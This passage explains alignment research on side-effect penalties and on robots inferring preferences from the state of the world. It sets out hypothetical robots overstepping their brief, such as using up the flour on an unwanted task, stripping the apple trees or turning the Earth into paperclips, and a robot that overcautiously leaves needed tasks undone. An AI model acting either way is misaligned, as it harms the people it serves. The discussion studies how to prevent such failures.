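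Krakovna and Shah differed more on catastrophe. Krakovna described work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", which might stop an AI from turning the Earth into paperclips even if it never learned exactly what people want. A penalty on side effects can also work in a place where nobody has lived. Shah did not run RLSP in Krakovna's test worlds because no person had shaped them.

The two approaches could also work together. An inferred reward may contain mistakes, and *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests using an impact measure to guard against extreme behaviour when the designer knows that the utility function may be flawed.

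### Tasks that nobody asked for

Shah and colleagues were unsure whether a robot should take up tasks that it only infers, since it might do one of these instead of the task Alice set. Caution makes sense because doing an unwanted task can use up the flour, while obeying an unnecessary prohibition often only means taking a detour. Evidence of tasks is also more fragile than evidence of prohibitions, as the tests with too long a horizon showed. And a linear reward keeps rising with every apple picked, so if Alice picked two for a pie, a robot that continues her work will strip the trees.

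A robot that refused every inferred task would cause problems too. In the hard battery world, it would let the train stop, and in a house it might let Alice's plant die after she had watered it for years. A sensible compromise is for the robot to ask Alice about the tasks it infers. If it finds two apples in a basket, it can ask whether she wants more, and if she is out, the apples can usually wait. The train can't wait as long, and nobody will replace the last battery once the robot has used it, so a robot that can't reach Alice has to act on its best estimate of what she wants.
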